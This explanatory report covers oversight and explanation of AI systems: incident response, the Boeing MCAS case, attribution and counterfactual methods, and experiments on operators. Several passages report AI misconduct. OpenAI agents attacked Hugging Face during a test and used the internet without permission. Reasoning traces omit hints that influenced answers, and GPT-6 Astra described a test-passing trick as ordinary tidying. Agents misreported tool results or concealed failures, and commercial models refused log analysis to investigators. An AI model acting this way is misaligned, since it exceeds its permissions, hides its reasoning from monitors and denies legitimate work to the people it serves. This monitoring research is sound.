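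Engineers quickly contained the faults they could fix by undoing a change. They found the change that caused the stray characters and rolled it back the same day. For the dropped words, they rolled back one model on 4 September and another on 12 September, the second after noticing that users' complaints about it fitted the same bug. They also rolled back Sonnet 4 as a precaution, though they couldn't reproduce the bug there. The misdirected requests needed a new fix, which took two weeks to reach every platform.

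Knight Capital was a US stockbroker that handled about a tenth of trading in listed American shares. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the SEC, the US financial markets regulator, describes its failure in detail. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

In July 2012 Knight set out to install new trading software on eight servers, but a technician missed one. That server still had code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new software reused a setting that had once switched the old code on. When the market opened on 1 August, customers' orders activated the old code, which no longer detected when an order was complete. It made more than four million trades from 212 customer orders in about 45 minutes.

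Knight lost over $460 million, or roughly $10 million for every minute the system kept trading. At that rate, disconnecting it after five minutes would have limited the loss to about $50 million.

Knight's main problem was stopping the faulty system, not detecting the fault. Starting at 8.01 a.m., its software sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error involving the old code, but Knight had not designed these emails as alerts and staff generally did not read them. Senior employees noticed a large, unexplained position as soon as the market opened. But Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, and its technicians tried to find the cause while the system was still trading.

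In one attempted repair, Knight removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked correctly. The old code then handled orders on those servers too, and the number of bad trades increased. Rolling back is safe only if the earlier version still works with everything that has changed around it, and Knight had not retested the old code since altering it in 2005.

An automatic stop would have acted far faster than any of the staff could. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares were accumulating, but had not connected it to anything that could halt trading. The unwanted positions eventually reached about $6.65 billion, and if they grew at a steady rate, they passed the limit in about one second.

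OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July 2026, during an internal test. *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, a Tom's Hardware article citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that Hugging Face noticed the intrusion itself and ended it two days later. Hugging Face published a notice on 16 July without knowing who was responsible.

On 19 July OpenAI received an alert about unusual activity on its systems. The next day its staff linked it to the attack, informed Hugging Face and began containment. The attack had started nine days earlier, and Hugging Face had already stopped it. OpenAI reported by 23 July that it had shut down all work involving the family of research models mainly responsible. It later found another copy and shut that down on 29 July.

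OpenAI had earlier chances to act. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that an internal team had seen agents use the internet without permission about a month before a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. On-call staff investigated the alert, traced it to the test, and decided the test could continue.

After another alert on 5 July, OpenAI took one affected internal service offline, made some fixes and restarted its cyber tests on 7 July. The attack began four days later. OpenAI accepts that some of the early signals could have led to a faster response. Pausing the tests in June might have prevented the attack, but it would have delayed some research.

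### What made some responses faster

In these cases, experts were fastest when they could return to an earlier version that they knew worked. OpenAI and Anthropic could both do this within about a day of finding the problem. In July 2026, OpenAI had no such option and had to find and stop every running copy of a model. The last copy was found nine days after containment began. A list of where each model was running would have helped there as much as a saved version helps with a faulty update.

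The slow parts were noticing that scattered complaints or alerts had a common cause, and deciding to act before the cause was clear. Rao and colleagues describe best practice for monitoring deployed AI as "nascent", so other organisations probably also have trouble connecting such signals. More expert staff would not necessarily have sped up the decision to act. Knight had technicians working throughout the 45 minutes, and OpenAI's on-call staff examined the June alert and misjudged it.

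Authority to stop a system is of little use without a rule about when to use it. Under OpenAI's 30-minute rule, staff who are unsure now need a good reason to let the activity continue. The company also plans to specify who can pause a system and who can approve restarting it. Its leaders responsible for incident response had not understood how significant the agents' earlier behaviour was, although others in the company had seen some of it.

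Logs made diagnosis faster at Hugging Face, but keeping and reading them can compromise users' privacy. Anthropic restricts its engineers' access to users' conversations to protect privacy, and this made it harder to find examples of the faults. The company's solution is to run quality tests continuously on its live systems and to develop better tools for investigating the complaints that users choose to send. An agency that holds payslips and medical letters might reasonably accept a slower diagnosis to protect people's privacy.

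The evidence for rehearsal is weaker, since none of these accounts compares a team that had practised with one that had not. However, Hugging Face ran into a problem while responding to its attack that a rehearsal would probably have revealed. The commercial AI models it first tried refused to analyse the attack logs, because their safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It had to switch to a model it could run on its own computers, and now advises others to have one ready.

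The benefits agency could practise by switching 1,000 claims back to the previous version of its model on a quiet day and timing how long it takes. It would need to clean up carefully afterwards. In October 2011 Knight ran a weekend disaster-recovery test with made-up data, and one of its trading desks was still using that data when the market opened on Monday, which cost nearly $7.5 million. Knight added a check of the test data to its recovery checklist and tightened the controls on that one system, but it did not check whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders.

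## Why a model's logic is hard to explain to operators

Knight Capital's technicians increased its losses because they didn't understand what their own software was doing. Operators usually know even less about the AI models they watch, because another company built them. The EDPS recommends giving operators a confidence score and a clear rationale for each decision, so that they can judge whether the logic is sound. Four obstacles make this advice hard to follow:

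1. A large model may have no description that is both true and short enough to use.
2. The provider may know something the operator needs and not pass it on.
3. An update can change the model after the operator has learned how it behaves.
4. Operators mainly need to know when the model will fail, and an account of its workings may not tell them.

Part of the difficulty in explaining models to operators is that companies don't share what they already know, which research can't change. People often call the whole difficulty the "black box" problem, which makes it sound as if one research breakthrough would solve it.

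### Too long to use or too short to be true

Suppose the benefits agency's model uses 20 yes-or-no facts about each claim. These facts have 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible combinations, and the model may give each one a different score. A table of all the scores would describe the model perfectly, but it would be too long for a reviewer to learn from. She could remember a summary such as "a missing document adds 0.20 to the score", but it would be wrong for claims where other facts change the document's effect.

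Language models are much harder to explain, because each output depends on billions of numbers. The provider has all of them and can repeat the arithmetic exactly, but its engineers learn almost nothing from this about why the model produced one answer rather than another. Any explanation short enough to read leaves out most of the calculation, and the operator can't tell whether the missing part mattered in the case she is reviewing.

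A rough summary that matched the model on 95 per cent of claims would still be a good introduction for a new reviewer. But the model's mistakes may be concentrated in the other 5 per cent, because unusual claims tend to be hard both to summarise and to score.

### What Boeing did not tell its pilots

Operators can lack an explanation even when the software is simple. The Boeing 737 MAX had a control program called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which used no machine learning. If a sensor indicated that the nose was too high while a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up, MCAS moved part of the tail to push the nose down. If the pilot corrected this with the electric trim switches, MCAS could act again five seconds later. The pilot could stop MCAS with another pair of switches that cut off the tail's electric motor.

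Boeing chose not to tell the vast majority of MAX pilots that MCAS existed, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. In March 2016 Boeing approved a redesign that let MCAS act at lower speeds. A few hours later, it asked the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual.

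Boeing's chief technical pilot told the FAA that MCAS was "completely transparent to the flight crew", meaning that they would not notice it. The Committee's staff could not establish whether he knew about the redesign. Boeing also had a commercial reason to downplay MCAS, because it wanted the MAX to handle so much like older 737s that pilots would not need simulator training.

In October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS more than 20 times on a Lion Air flight, which crashed and killed all 189 people on board. A different crew had faced the same fault on the aircraft's previous flight. They found the right switches without knowing about MCAS, but took 3 minutes and 40 seconds to do so.

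Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* reports that regulators then ordered airlines to give pilots Boeing's instructions for dealing with the problem, but not formal training. Less than five months after the first crash, MCAS forced down an Ethiopian Airlines flight, killing 157 people. US accident investigators maintained that the crew could have recovered by following the existing procedures, but they also found that Boeing had never tested how pilots would cope with all the alarms such a sensor fault sets off.

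An explanation might have saved the Lion Air crew time. But the second crash suggests that written instructions are no substitute for practice or for a design that can tolerate one broken sensor.

AI providers also withhold useful information. Rao and colleagues list poor sharing of information about data, model components and incidents among the problems that affect every kind of monitoring. For example, the benefits agency may not know whether its model was trained on any claims by delivery workers. Better explanation software would not provide this information, but the software company could give it in a sentence, so the agency should require it in the contract.

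### Explanations that go out of date

In 2014 Boeing gave Southwest Airlines a presentation that described MCAS as operating near a stall, outside normal flight, and moving the trim wheel only a little. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure points out that this was two years before the redesign gave MCAS a wider range and more authority. Anyone who remembered the presentation in 2018 would have underestimated MCAS.

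Descriptions of AI models can go out of date in weeks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the company's most capable widely available model, released on 3 September 2026. By the end of that month, OpenAI had revised the card on three dates. It corrected the model's scores on a health test, added results from updated alignment tests, and explained more fully what its tests could not show. The revisions suggest that OpenAI was trying to keep the card accurate, but a deployer who had copied the original figures into a staff handbook would have had to notice each change to keep the handbook current.

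Operators also build their own explanations from experience. Suppose a reviewer has learned that the fraud model overreacts to changed addresses, so she cancels most of those flags. If the software company fixes the fault without telling her, she will keep cancelling those flags even though most of them are now right. The agency can reduce this risk by putting the model's version on every explanation and telling reviewers which kinds of claim an update scores differently. It will already know which kinds if it compares the two versions before switching.

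### Knowing when the model will fail

Suppose a reviewer's screen shows "five employers in one year" beside a flagged claim, and this is the main reason for the high score. The explanation is faithful, but it would appear beside an honest delivery worker's claim as well as a fraudulent one. The reviewer would learn more from "reviewers cancelled 140 of the last 200 flags like this one", even though that doesn't explain how the model works.

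A track record covers only failures that someone has already found, but knowledge of how a system works can help predict new ones. In December 2015, a Boeing engineer asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. The engineer could ask this before any accident because the question followed directly from the design.

Boeing also had evidence about failure that a description of the software would not have included. In a simulator session in 2012, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing's safety case assumed that pilots would respond within about four seconds. Boeing repeated the ten-second result in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, but the Committee found no sign that it had told the FAA, the airlines or their pilots.

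Operators could therefore use both kinds of information, but most explanation software provides only an account of what influenced an output. Experiments are needed to determine whether explanations improve operators' decisions.

### Dividing a score among its causes

*Feature attribution* gives each input a number for how much it contributed to an output. One popular way to calculate these numbers comes from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley worked out how to divide a team's winnings among players who had contributed different amounts. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), Lundberg and Lee adapted the idea to machine learning by treating the inputs as the players and the model's output as the winnings.

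Suppose a simpler fraud model looks for only two signs, a missing document and a changed address, and gives these scores:

| | Address unchanged | Address changed |
|---|---|---|
| Document present | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Document missing | 0.30 | 0.60 |

A claim with both signs scores 0.60, which is 0.50 above the score of a claim with neither. To divide the 0.50, the method adds the signs one at a time, in every possible order, and averages what each one contributes:

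| Order | Missing document adds | Changed address adds |
|---|---|---|
| Document, then address | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Address, then document | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Average | 0.30 | 0.20 |

The general formula for the share of an input *i* is:

φ(*i*) = Σ (|*S*|! × (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!) × (*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*))

Here *n* is the number of inputs, *S* is any set of inputs that does not include *i*, |*S*| is its size, and *v*(*S*) is the score when only the inputs in *S* are present. The last bracket is the amount that *i* adds when it joins the set. The factorials give the weight, which is the fraction of all orders in which exactly the inputs in *S* come before *i*, and Σ adds up the results for every *S*. With two inputs, both weights are one half, so the missing document's share is ½ × (0.30 − 0.10) + ½ × (0.60 − 0.20) = 0.30.

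The shares always add up to the difference being explained, and an input that never affects the score gets a share of zero. These properties are sensible, but they don't make the numbers easy to interpret. If a missing document arrived, the score would fall from 0.60 to 0.20, a drop of 0.40, but a reviewer who sees "missing document: 0.30" will naturally assume a drop of 0.30.

The two signs interact. The document alone adds 0.20 and the address alone adds 0.10, but together they add 0.50, which is 0.20 more than the sum of their separate effects. Shapley's method splits this extra 0.20 equally between the two signs. Removing the document removes all of it, because the extra occurs only when both signs are present.

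This could change a decision if the agency flags claims that score above 0.25. The reviewer would expect the claim to score 0.30 after the document arrived and stay flagged, but it would score 0.20 and no longer be flagged.

The result also depends on which claims the agency compares this one with. Suppose it uses claims from people who have also recently changed address, so the starting score is 0.20. The missing document now gets 0.40 and the changed address gets nothing. Neither calculation is wrong, but the screen would need to show which comparison it uses. With inputs such as age or income, which every claimant has, somebody must always choose what to compare them with.

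### When attribution methods disagree

A simpler form of attribution removes each input in turn and measures how far the score falls. On the two-sign claim, it gives 0.40 to the document and 0.30 to the address. These add up to 0.70 because the method counts the effect of the combination twice, but it still ranks the signs in the same order as Shapley's method.

With three inputs, the removal method and Shapley's method can rank the inputs in opposite orders. Suppose a claimant's score rises by 0.30 if the payslip, the bank statement or both are missing, and by another 0.10 if the address has changed. If all three signs are present, removing either missing-document sign leaves the score unchanged, because the other still adds 0.30. The removal method therefore gives each document zero and ranks the address as the most important input. Shapley's method gives each document 0.15 and the address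 0.10, so it ranks the address as the least important.

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), by Krishna and colleagues, studied how often explanation methods conflict in practice and drew on interviews with data scientists, 84 per cent of whom said they had encountered such conflicts in their daily work. The researchers called for evaluation measures that would help people tell reliable explanations from unreliable ones.

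*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) instead proposes adjusting a model's training so that explanation methods agree more often. It notes that people have little evidence about which method to trust when two conflict. More agreement would make explanations somewhat less confusing for operators, but two methods that agree can still both be misleading.

In the payslip example, the methods give different results because they measure different things. Removal shows what would happen if one fact changed, while Shapley's method divides the whole score among the facts. A reviewer who is waiting for a late payslip needs the result from removal, but if the screen calls both numbers "importance", she cannot tell which one she is seeing. Real tools also estimate their numbers, because checking every combination of inputs takes too long, so some of the differences may be errors.

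### Counterfactual explanations

A *counterfactual explanation* describes a change to the inputs that would have led to a different output. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed it for automated decisions in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017). For a flagged claim *x*, the software searches for an altered claim *x′* that scores below the threshold and differs from *x* as little as possible.

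With the threshold at 0.25, the explanation for the claim with both signs would be "the model would not have flagged this claim if the document had been present". The reviewer knows what to look for and doesn't have to do arithmetic with interacting signs. The agency can check the statement by changing that input and running the model again.

Several changes may work equally well. If the threshold were 0.50, either supplying the document or keeping the old address would clear the claim, and someone would have to decide which to show. The claimant can act only on the first, because she can't undo a house move. The software also needs a rule for comparing changes of different kinds, such as one fewer employer and £200 less income, and the explanation depends on that rule.

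The explanation describes the model at one moment and may be a poor guide to the facts of the case. A forged document could clear the flag, while an honest claimant who sends the right document three weeks later could find that an updated model still flags her claim. Precise counterfactuals would also help fraudsters learn what to change, so an agency might show reviewers more detail than it shows claimants.

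### Using a simple model instead

The two-sign fraud model needs no attributions, because its table of four scores describes it completely. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019) that organisations should use models like this for important decisions wherever they can. She points out that an explanation that matched a complicated model perfectly would be equivalent to the model, so nobody would need the original. Any simpler explanation must be wrong in some cases. If it matches the model 90 per cent of the time, an operator cannot rely on it for any particular case.

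Rudin also disputes that complicated models are usually more accurate. Her best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. A short list of rules based on age, sex and number of previous offences predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS. A defendant could check each rule against his own record, and a clerk could spot a mistyped number of offences.

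Her argument is convincing for data in tables with meaningful columns, such as most of what a benefits agency holds. It is harder to apply to photographs and free text. Researchers have built image models that are easier to interpret, but nobody knows how to write a short list of rules that could do a coding agent's work.

A simple model may also be less accurate. If its accuracy were one percentage point lower, the agency would make 500 more mistakes a day across 50,000 claims. Rudin argues that people who can see how a model works will find faults in the data and improve it, which should narrow the gap. The agency can train both kinds of model on the same past claims and compare their errors, and it should expect a supplier of the complicated one to demonstrate a real advantage.

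A readable rule can still be wrong. A rule that added points for five employers would have become unfair to delivery workers, just as the original model did. But the first reviewer to see the rule would probably have recognised the problem and could have told the software company which line to change.

### Reasoning traces

A *reasoning trace*, or chain of thought, is the text a language model writes while working towards an answer or action. It is much easier to read than a list of attributions. It may also be more informative than a justification the model writes afterwards. The model produces each new word from the words before it, so the trace can affect the answer.

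A model does a great deal of calculation before each word, and nothing forces its written reasoning to describe that calculation. Providers train reasoning models largely by rewarding correct answers, which encourages text that helps the model reach the answer, whether or not it mentions everything that influenced the result. The model has also learned from an enormous number of human arguments, so it can write a plausible case for almost any conclusion.

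Researchers test whether a model's stated reasoning is faithful by adding something irrelevant to a question. If the answer changes, they check whether the reasoning mentions the addition. In one test from *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 sample questions whose correct answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions and wrote arguments for it. Biases of this sort reduced accuracy by as much as 36 per cent, but only one of the 426 explanations they reviewed mentioned the bias.

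Those models were not trained to reason at length before answering. Anthropic's 2025 paper *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* tested two that were. It added hints about the answer to multiple-choice questions and measured how often the models mentioned the hint when they switched to the hinted answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 25 per cent of these cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39 per cent. The reasoning traces that left the hint out were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so a detailed trace was not necessarily honest.

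A model can use a hint of this kind without any written working, so the hint is easy to leave out of its trace. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried more complicated hints in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). When models needed written working to benefit from a hint, their traces nearly always showed that they had used it. This is encouraging for anyone watching for elaborate misconduct, but less helpful to a benefits reviewer, because a model can easily be swayed by a surname or an address without writing anything down.

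### GPT-6 Astra's shorter traces

By 2026, reasoning traces had become an important part of AI companies' own monitoring. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* reports that several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a 2025 paper calling traces a valuable but "fragile" way to watch agents. *Monitorability* is how well a monitor can work out facts about a model's behaviour from what it can see. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledged that the model's monitorability was lower than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

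OpenAI measured this by having a second model answer questions about what Astra had done, such as whether a hint had influenced its answer. When nobody had told Astra to hide anything, a monitor that read only the traces did worse with Astra than with Sol at most trace lengths, mainly because Astra wrote shorter traces and more of them were empty or nearly empty. Most of the gap closed when Astra wrote longer traces.

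In two of the tests, the gap remained even with longer traces. In one set of health questions, information the researchers added changed Astra's answers, but the reasons in its traces seemed unrelated to that information. Astra's final answers to the same questions mentioned the added information more often than Sol's did. An operator would therefore have learned more from Astra than from Sol by reading only the answers, but less by relying on the traces.

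A model's wording can also mislead a reviewer who skims its trace, whether or not the wording is deliberate. In a set of impossible programming tasks, Astra often described a trick for passing the tests as ordinary tidying of the code, whereas Sol more openly described it as getting round a restriction. OpenAI does not take this difference as proof of deliberate concealment.

Astra can also control its traces far better than earlier models. OpenAI gave it instructions for its traces, such as avoiding certain words or writing only in lower case. Among traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), Astra followed the instruction 60.9 per cent of the time, against 16.1 per cent for Sol. In one example, OpenAI told Astra to think about anything except the question. Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk in its trace and then answered a history question correctly, so it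 evidently didn't need to write down its reasoning for that question.

OpenAI has not seen Astra hide complex reasoning inside innocent-looking text, so the danger may be mostly limited to tasks that need little written reasoning. It also reports that Astra behaves better than Sol overall. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misbehaviour. But if the system that raised the flags relied partly on traces, some of the difference could be due to less revealing traces rather than better behaviour.

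The company ran these tests itself and used another model as the monitor, so they don't show how well a human operator would do. Operators also may not see the full trace. When OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, o1, in 2024, it showed users a summary and withheld the full trace, partly for competitive reasons. A reviewer who reads such a summary is relying on it to match the trace, and on the trace to reflect how the model reached its decision.

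An operator can learn much more from what a trace includes than from what it leaves out. Suppose an agent at the benefits agency writes "the fraud score is 87, so I will suspend payment". The reviewer then knows that the agent probably gave the score too much weight. If it instead writes a careful argument based on the payslips, she can't assume the score had no influence, but she could find out by running the claim again without the score.

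### Reading the model's internal state

Researchers can also examine a model's calculation directly. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), a team at Anthropic replaced parts of Claude 3.5 Haiku with an approximation made of more readable pieces, many of which corresponded to recognisable concepts. They traced how the pieces affected one another, then suppressed some of them in the real model to see whether its output changed as predicted.

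In one example, a model added 36 and 59 by estimating the size of the answer along one path, working out the last digit along another, and combining the results. When asked how it had done the sum, it described adding the ones and carrying the 1, as children learn at school. It had learned to explain addition from human writing but had learned to do addition in some other way, so its explanation was sensible but didn't match the method it had used.

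The method is still far too slow for daily oversight. The researchers reported that a prompt of a few dozen words could take hours to analyse, and that the method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The approximation also leaves out part of the original calculation and, like any other summary, becomes less accurate as it gets shorter. The method would be better suited to investigating a serious failure than to reviewing a queue of 1,000 claims.

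*Activation monitoring* is more practical for routine use. Engineers record a model's internal numbers during examples of good and bad behaviour, then train a small program to tell them apart. The program can run on every output and raise an alert, which may be all an operator needs. However, it can't explain the alert, and it may miss kinds of misbehaviour that were not in the examples. OpenAI names activation monitoring as one possible complement to reading traces. It also says it will not accept a further loss of monitorability beyond a certain limit unless it finds new ways to show that its models are safe.

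### Long logs and several agents

A fraud model produces one score per claim, but an agent may take dozens of steps to process the same claim. Mitchell and colleagues list what an overseer would have to follow, including the agent's reasoning, plans, tool choices, instructions to those tools and messages to other components. This information arrives quickly and in different places, and some of it can change or disappear before anyone reads it. They conclude that even a simple question, such as why an agent changed its plan, can be impossible to answer in practice.

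If an agent took 40 steps on each of the 1,000 claims the agency flags daily, its log would grow by 40,000 entries a day. Reading them at ten seconds each would take about 111 hours, two-thirds as long as reviewing the claims themselves. A second model could summarise the log, but then the reviewer would have to trust that the summary left out nothing important.

Unlike a reasoning trace, a log of actions shows what an agent did regardless of what the agent writes, provided ordinary software records each action as it happens. Mitchell and colleagues note that agents sometimes invent tools that do not exist, misreport what a tool returned or write reports that conceal failures. They cite research in which efforts to improve models' reasoning made the tool errors more common. But actions alone often don't reveal the reason for a decision. In OpenAI's tests, monitors that could read traces did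 substantially better than those limited to actions and final answers.

When a system uses several agents, the cause of an error may not appear in any one agent's account. Mitchell and colleagues describe failures in which one agent does not pass on information that another needs, or the agent that needs it does not request it.

Suppose a claimant's employer entered her February wages late. One agent reads the tax record and notes the late entry, but reports only that her recorded income is £500 higher than she declared. A second agent finds that this difference exceeds the agency's limit. A third suspends her payments and gives the difference as the reason. Each agent explains its own step accurately, but the suspension is wrong because the first agent didn't report the late entry.

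To find this fault, a reviewer needs a record of what each agent received as well as what it did. She can then run the second agent's step several times with the missing date added and several times without it, since an agent can respond differently to the same input. If the suspension disappears only when the date is included, she has found the cause without understanding the inner workings of any of the three models.

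## What operators do with explanations

A reviewer can trace a wrongful suspension to a missing date only if she knows what each agent received and has time to rerun a step. Most operators have a few minutes and a short explanation. In most experiments so far, explanations have not helped people catch a model's mistakes, and some explanations have made people more likely to accept those mistakes. Explanations seem to work best when they let the operator check the model's answer quickly.

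### A test for explanations

An explanation helps oversight if it leads operators to accept more correct outputs and reject more wrong ones. Suppose the benefits agency's reviewers examine 100 flagged claims, of which 80 are fraudulent and 20 are honest. These invented figures compare three versions of their screen:

| | No explanation | Persuasive explanation | Useful explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
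| Correct flags accepted (of 80) | 64 | 72 | 72 |
| Wrong flags accepted (of 20) | 10 | 18 | 4 |
| Times reviewers agree with the model | 74 | 90 | 76 |
| Correct decisions | 74 | 74 | 88 |

The persuasive explanation raises the reviewers' agreement with the model from 74 to 90, but they make no more correct decisions, and eight more honest claimants lose their payments. The useful explanation hardly changes how often they agree, so a manager who tracked only agreement would wrongly choose the screen with the persuasive one.

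Overall accuracy can be misleading too. If 95 of the 100 flags were correct, the persuasive explanation would raise the average number of correct decisions from 78.5 to 86, because reviewers would accept nearly all the flags and most of those would be right. But they would catch only a tenth of the wrong flags, down from half. A good study therefore reports results separately for correct and wrong outputs.

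Some studies cannot distinguish careful readers from people who agree blindly with the AI. For example, *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* used only cases in which the AI's advice was correct, so people who agreed blindly would also have been right.

Operators' trust is also a poor measure of whether explanations help them. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, AI advice raised clinicians' average accuracy from 66.2 to 72.3 per cent. Adding explanations increased their trust and confidence but did not significantly increase their accuracy further.

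### Transparent models and unusual cases

Four experiments from before 2025 tested explanations that were mostly simpler than the ones language models now write. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) recruited 3,800 people online for a series of tests in which they estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Some saw the model's formula, which added $350,000 for each bathroom, while others saw only its prediction. The model used either two or eight facts about each apartment, but both versions made the same prediction for nearly every apartment.

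People who saw the two-fact formula were better at guessing what the model would predict. They did not follow its predictions any more closely on ordinary apartments, although doing so would have made them more accurate. The model badly overpriced one apartment, which had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and people who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who could not.

The same thing happened in a second experiment with lower prices. In a third, participants wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model, and the formula no longer made any difference. In the fourth, some participants saw a red notice pointing out the odd combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Those participants corrected the price more, and again the formula did no harm. The researchers think the formula gave people too much to look at, so they overlooked the strange layout.

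This is a problem for Rudin's argument that people who can see how a model works will find its faults. However, the researchers had themselves used the formula to work out which apartments the model would misprice. A readable model may help someone with time to study it but distract someone handling one case after another.

### Explanations compared with a confidence figure

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) tested whether explanations add anything to a figure for the AI's confidence. Participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school entrance test. The AI was about as accurate as people. Each version of each task had about 100 participants.

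People alone scored 82 per cent on the beer reviews, and the AI scored 84. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence scored 89, and those who also saw highlights of the words behind the answer scored 88, a difference that could be due to chance. Explanations written by a researcher did no better than the AI's. Explanations brought no significant gain on the book reviews or logic questions either.

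The average combined two opposite effects. An explanation of the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right but, on the beer reviews and the logic questions, less accurate when it was wrong. This is close to the persuasive explanation in the invented example.

The researchers also tried giving people arguments for each of the two most likely answers when the AI was unsure. People agreed with the AI less in those cases, as intended, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. They still had to spot cases where the AI was confident but wrong.

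### Clinicians and biased models

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether explanations protect experts from a bad model. In the study, 457 US clinicians read written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and assessed three possible causes. Without AI, they were 73.0 per cent accurate. About half then saw only a model's predictions, and the rest also saw a heatmap of the parts of the X-ray the model had relied on. Each clinician saw predictions from an ordinary model and from deliberately biased models.

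| Change in clinicians' accuracy | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The heatmaps recovered only about two points of the loss caused by the biased models, which could be chance. The data are compatible with anything from a small harm to a benefit of about seven points.

*Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, by Malcom and Smith, describes a model that rated pneumonia as likely for any patient aged 80 or over. The heatmaps highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density. This clue to the model's bias was hard to use, because a clinician had to recognise that the highlighted area showed bone density, connect that with age, and conclude that the model was using age as a shortcut.

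Heatmaps may add little even when the model is sound. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a test in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5 to 87.7 per cent with an AI's predictions. With explanations as well, it was 88.5 per cent, a further gain that was not statistically significant.

### Thinking before seeing the advice

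*To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested ways to change how people use an AI's advice. The 199 people in its analysis looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement. A simulated AI misidentified the ingredient a quarter of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, click a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it. The researchers call these steps *cognitive forcing functions*.

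| Share who picked the right ingredient | No AI | Immediate explanation | Explanation after a forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

When the AI was wrong, people who saw an immediate explanation were far less accurate than people with no help. The forcing steps recovered less than half of the lost accuracy. Overall accuracy was almost the same with a forcing step as with an immediate explanation, so people who went through a forcing step must have done slightly worse when the AI was right, at roughly 67 per cent compared with 72.

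A benefits agency might accept that drawback for suspensions, where wrongly following the model does serious harm. But the participants were members of the public who were paid a small amount to choose food, and the experiment took about 15 minutes. It does not show whether a reviewer would still think first after six months or would learn to click through.

### Explanations written by language models

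Language models can justify an answer in ordinary prose, which should suit operators better than a heatmap. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, found that one kind of written explanation helped. They asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 real cases each. One group worked alone. The other groups saw a diagnosis from GPT-4, now an old model, either with little or no explanation, at the top of a list of five possibilities, or with step-by-step reasoning.

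Radiologists who read a model's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked alone and 7.2 points more accurate than those who received only its diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps doctors identify and correct the model's mistakes.

Their figures for how often radiologists followed GPT-4 support a narrower conclusion. The ranges below depend on whether the accompanying explanation was correct.

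| Radiologists who followed GPT-4 | Bare diagnosis | List of five | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| When its diagnosis was correct | 81–90% | 75–88% | 91–94% |
| When its diagnosis was wrong | 25–31% | 63–80% | 30% |

Seeing GPT-4's reasoning, rather than only its diagnosis, led radiologists to accept more correct answers but not to reject more wrong ones. GPT-4 was wrong on only four of the 20 cases when it gave its reasoning, so the experiment provides little evidence about how doctors handle errors.

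The step-by-step group also received slightly better advice, because GPT-4 got 16 cases right when it reasoned in steps and 15 when it did not. When the researchers kept only the cases that GPT-4 got consistently right or consistently wrong across formats, the reasoning had no significant effect. But this removed cases in which the format could have mattered most, and the step-by-step group still did better in a separate analysis that adjusted for the quality of the advice.

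Radiologists shown the list of five usually followed the top entry when it was wrong. This was the most worrying result, because a list of alternatives is supposed to make doctors consider more than one possibility. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so doctors stop considering anything else.

### Supervising agents

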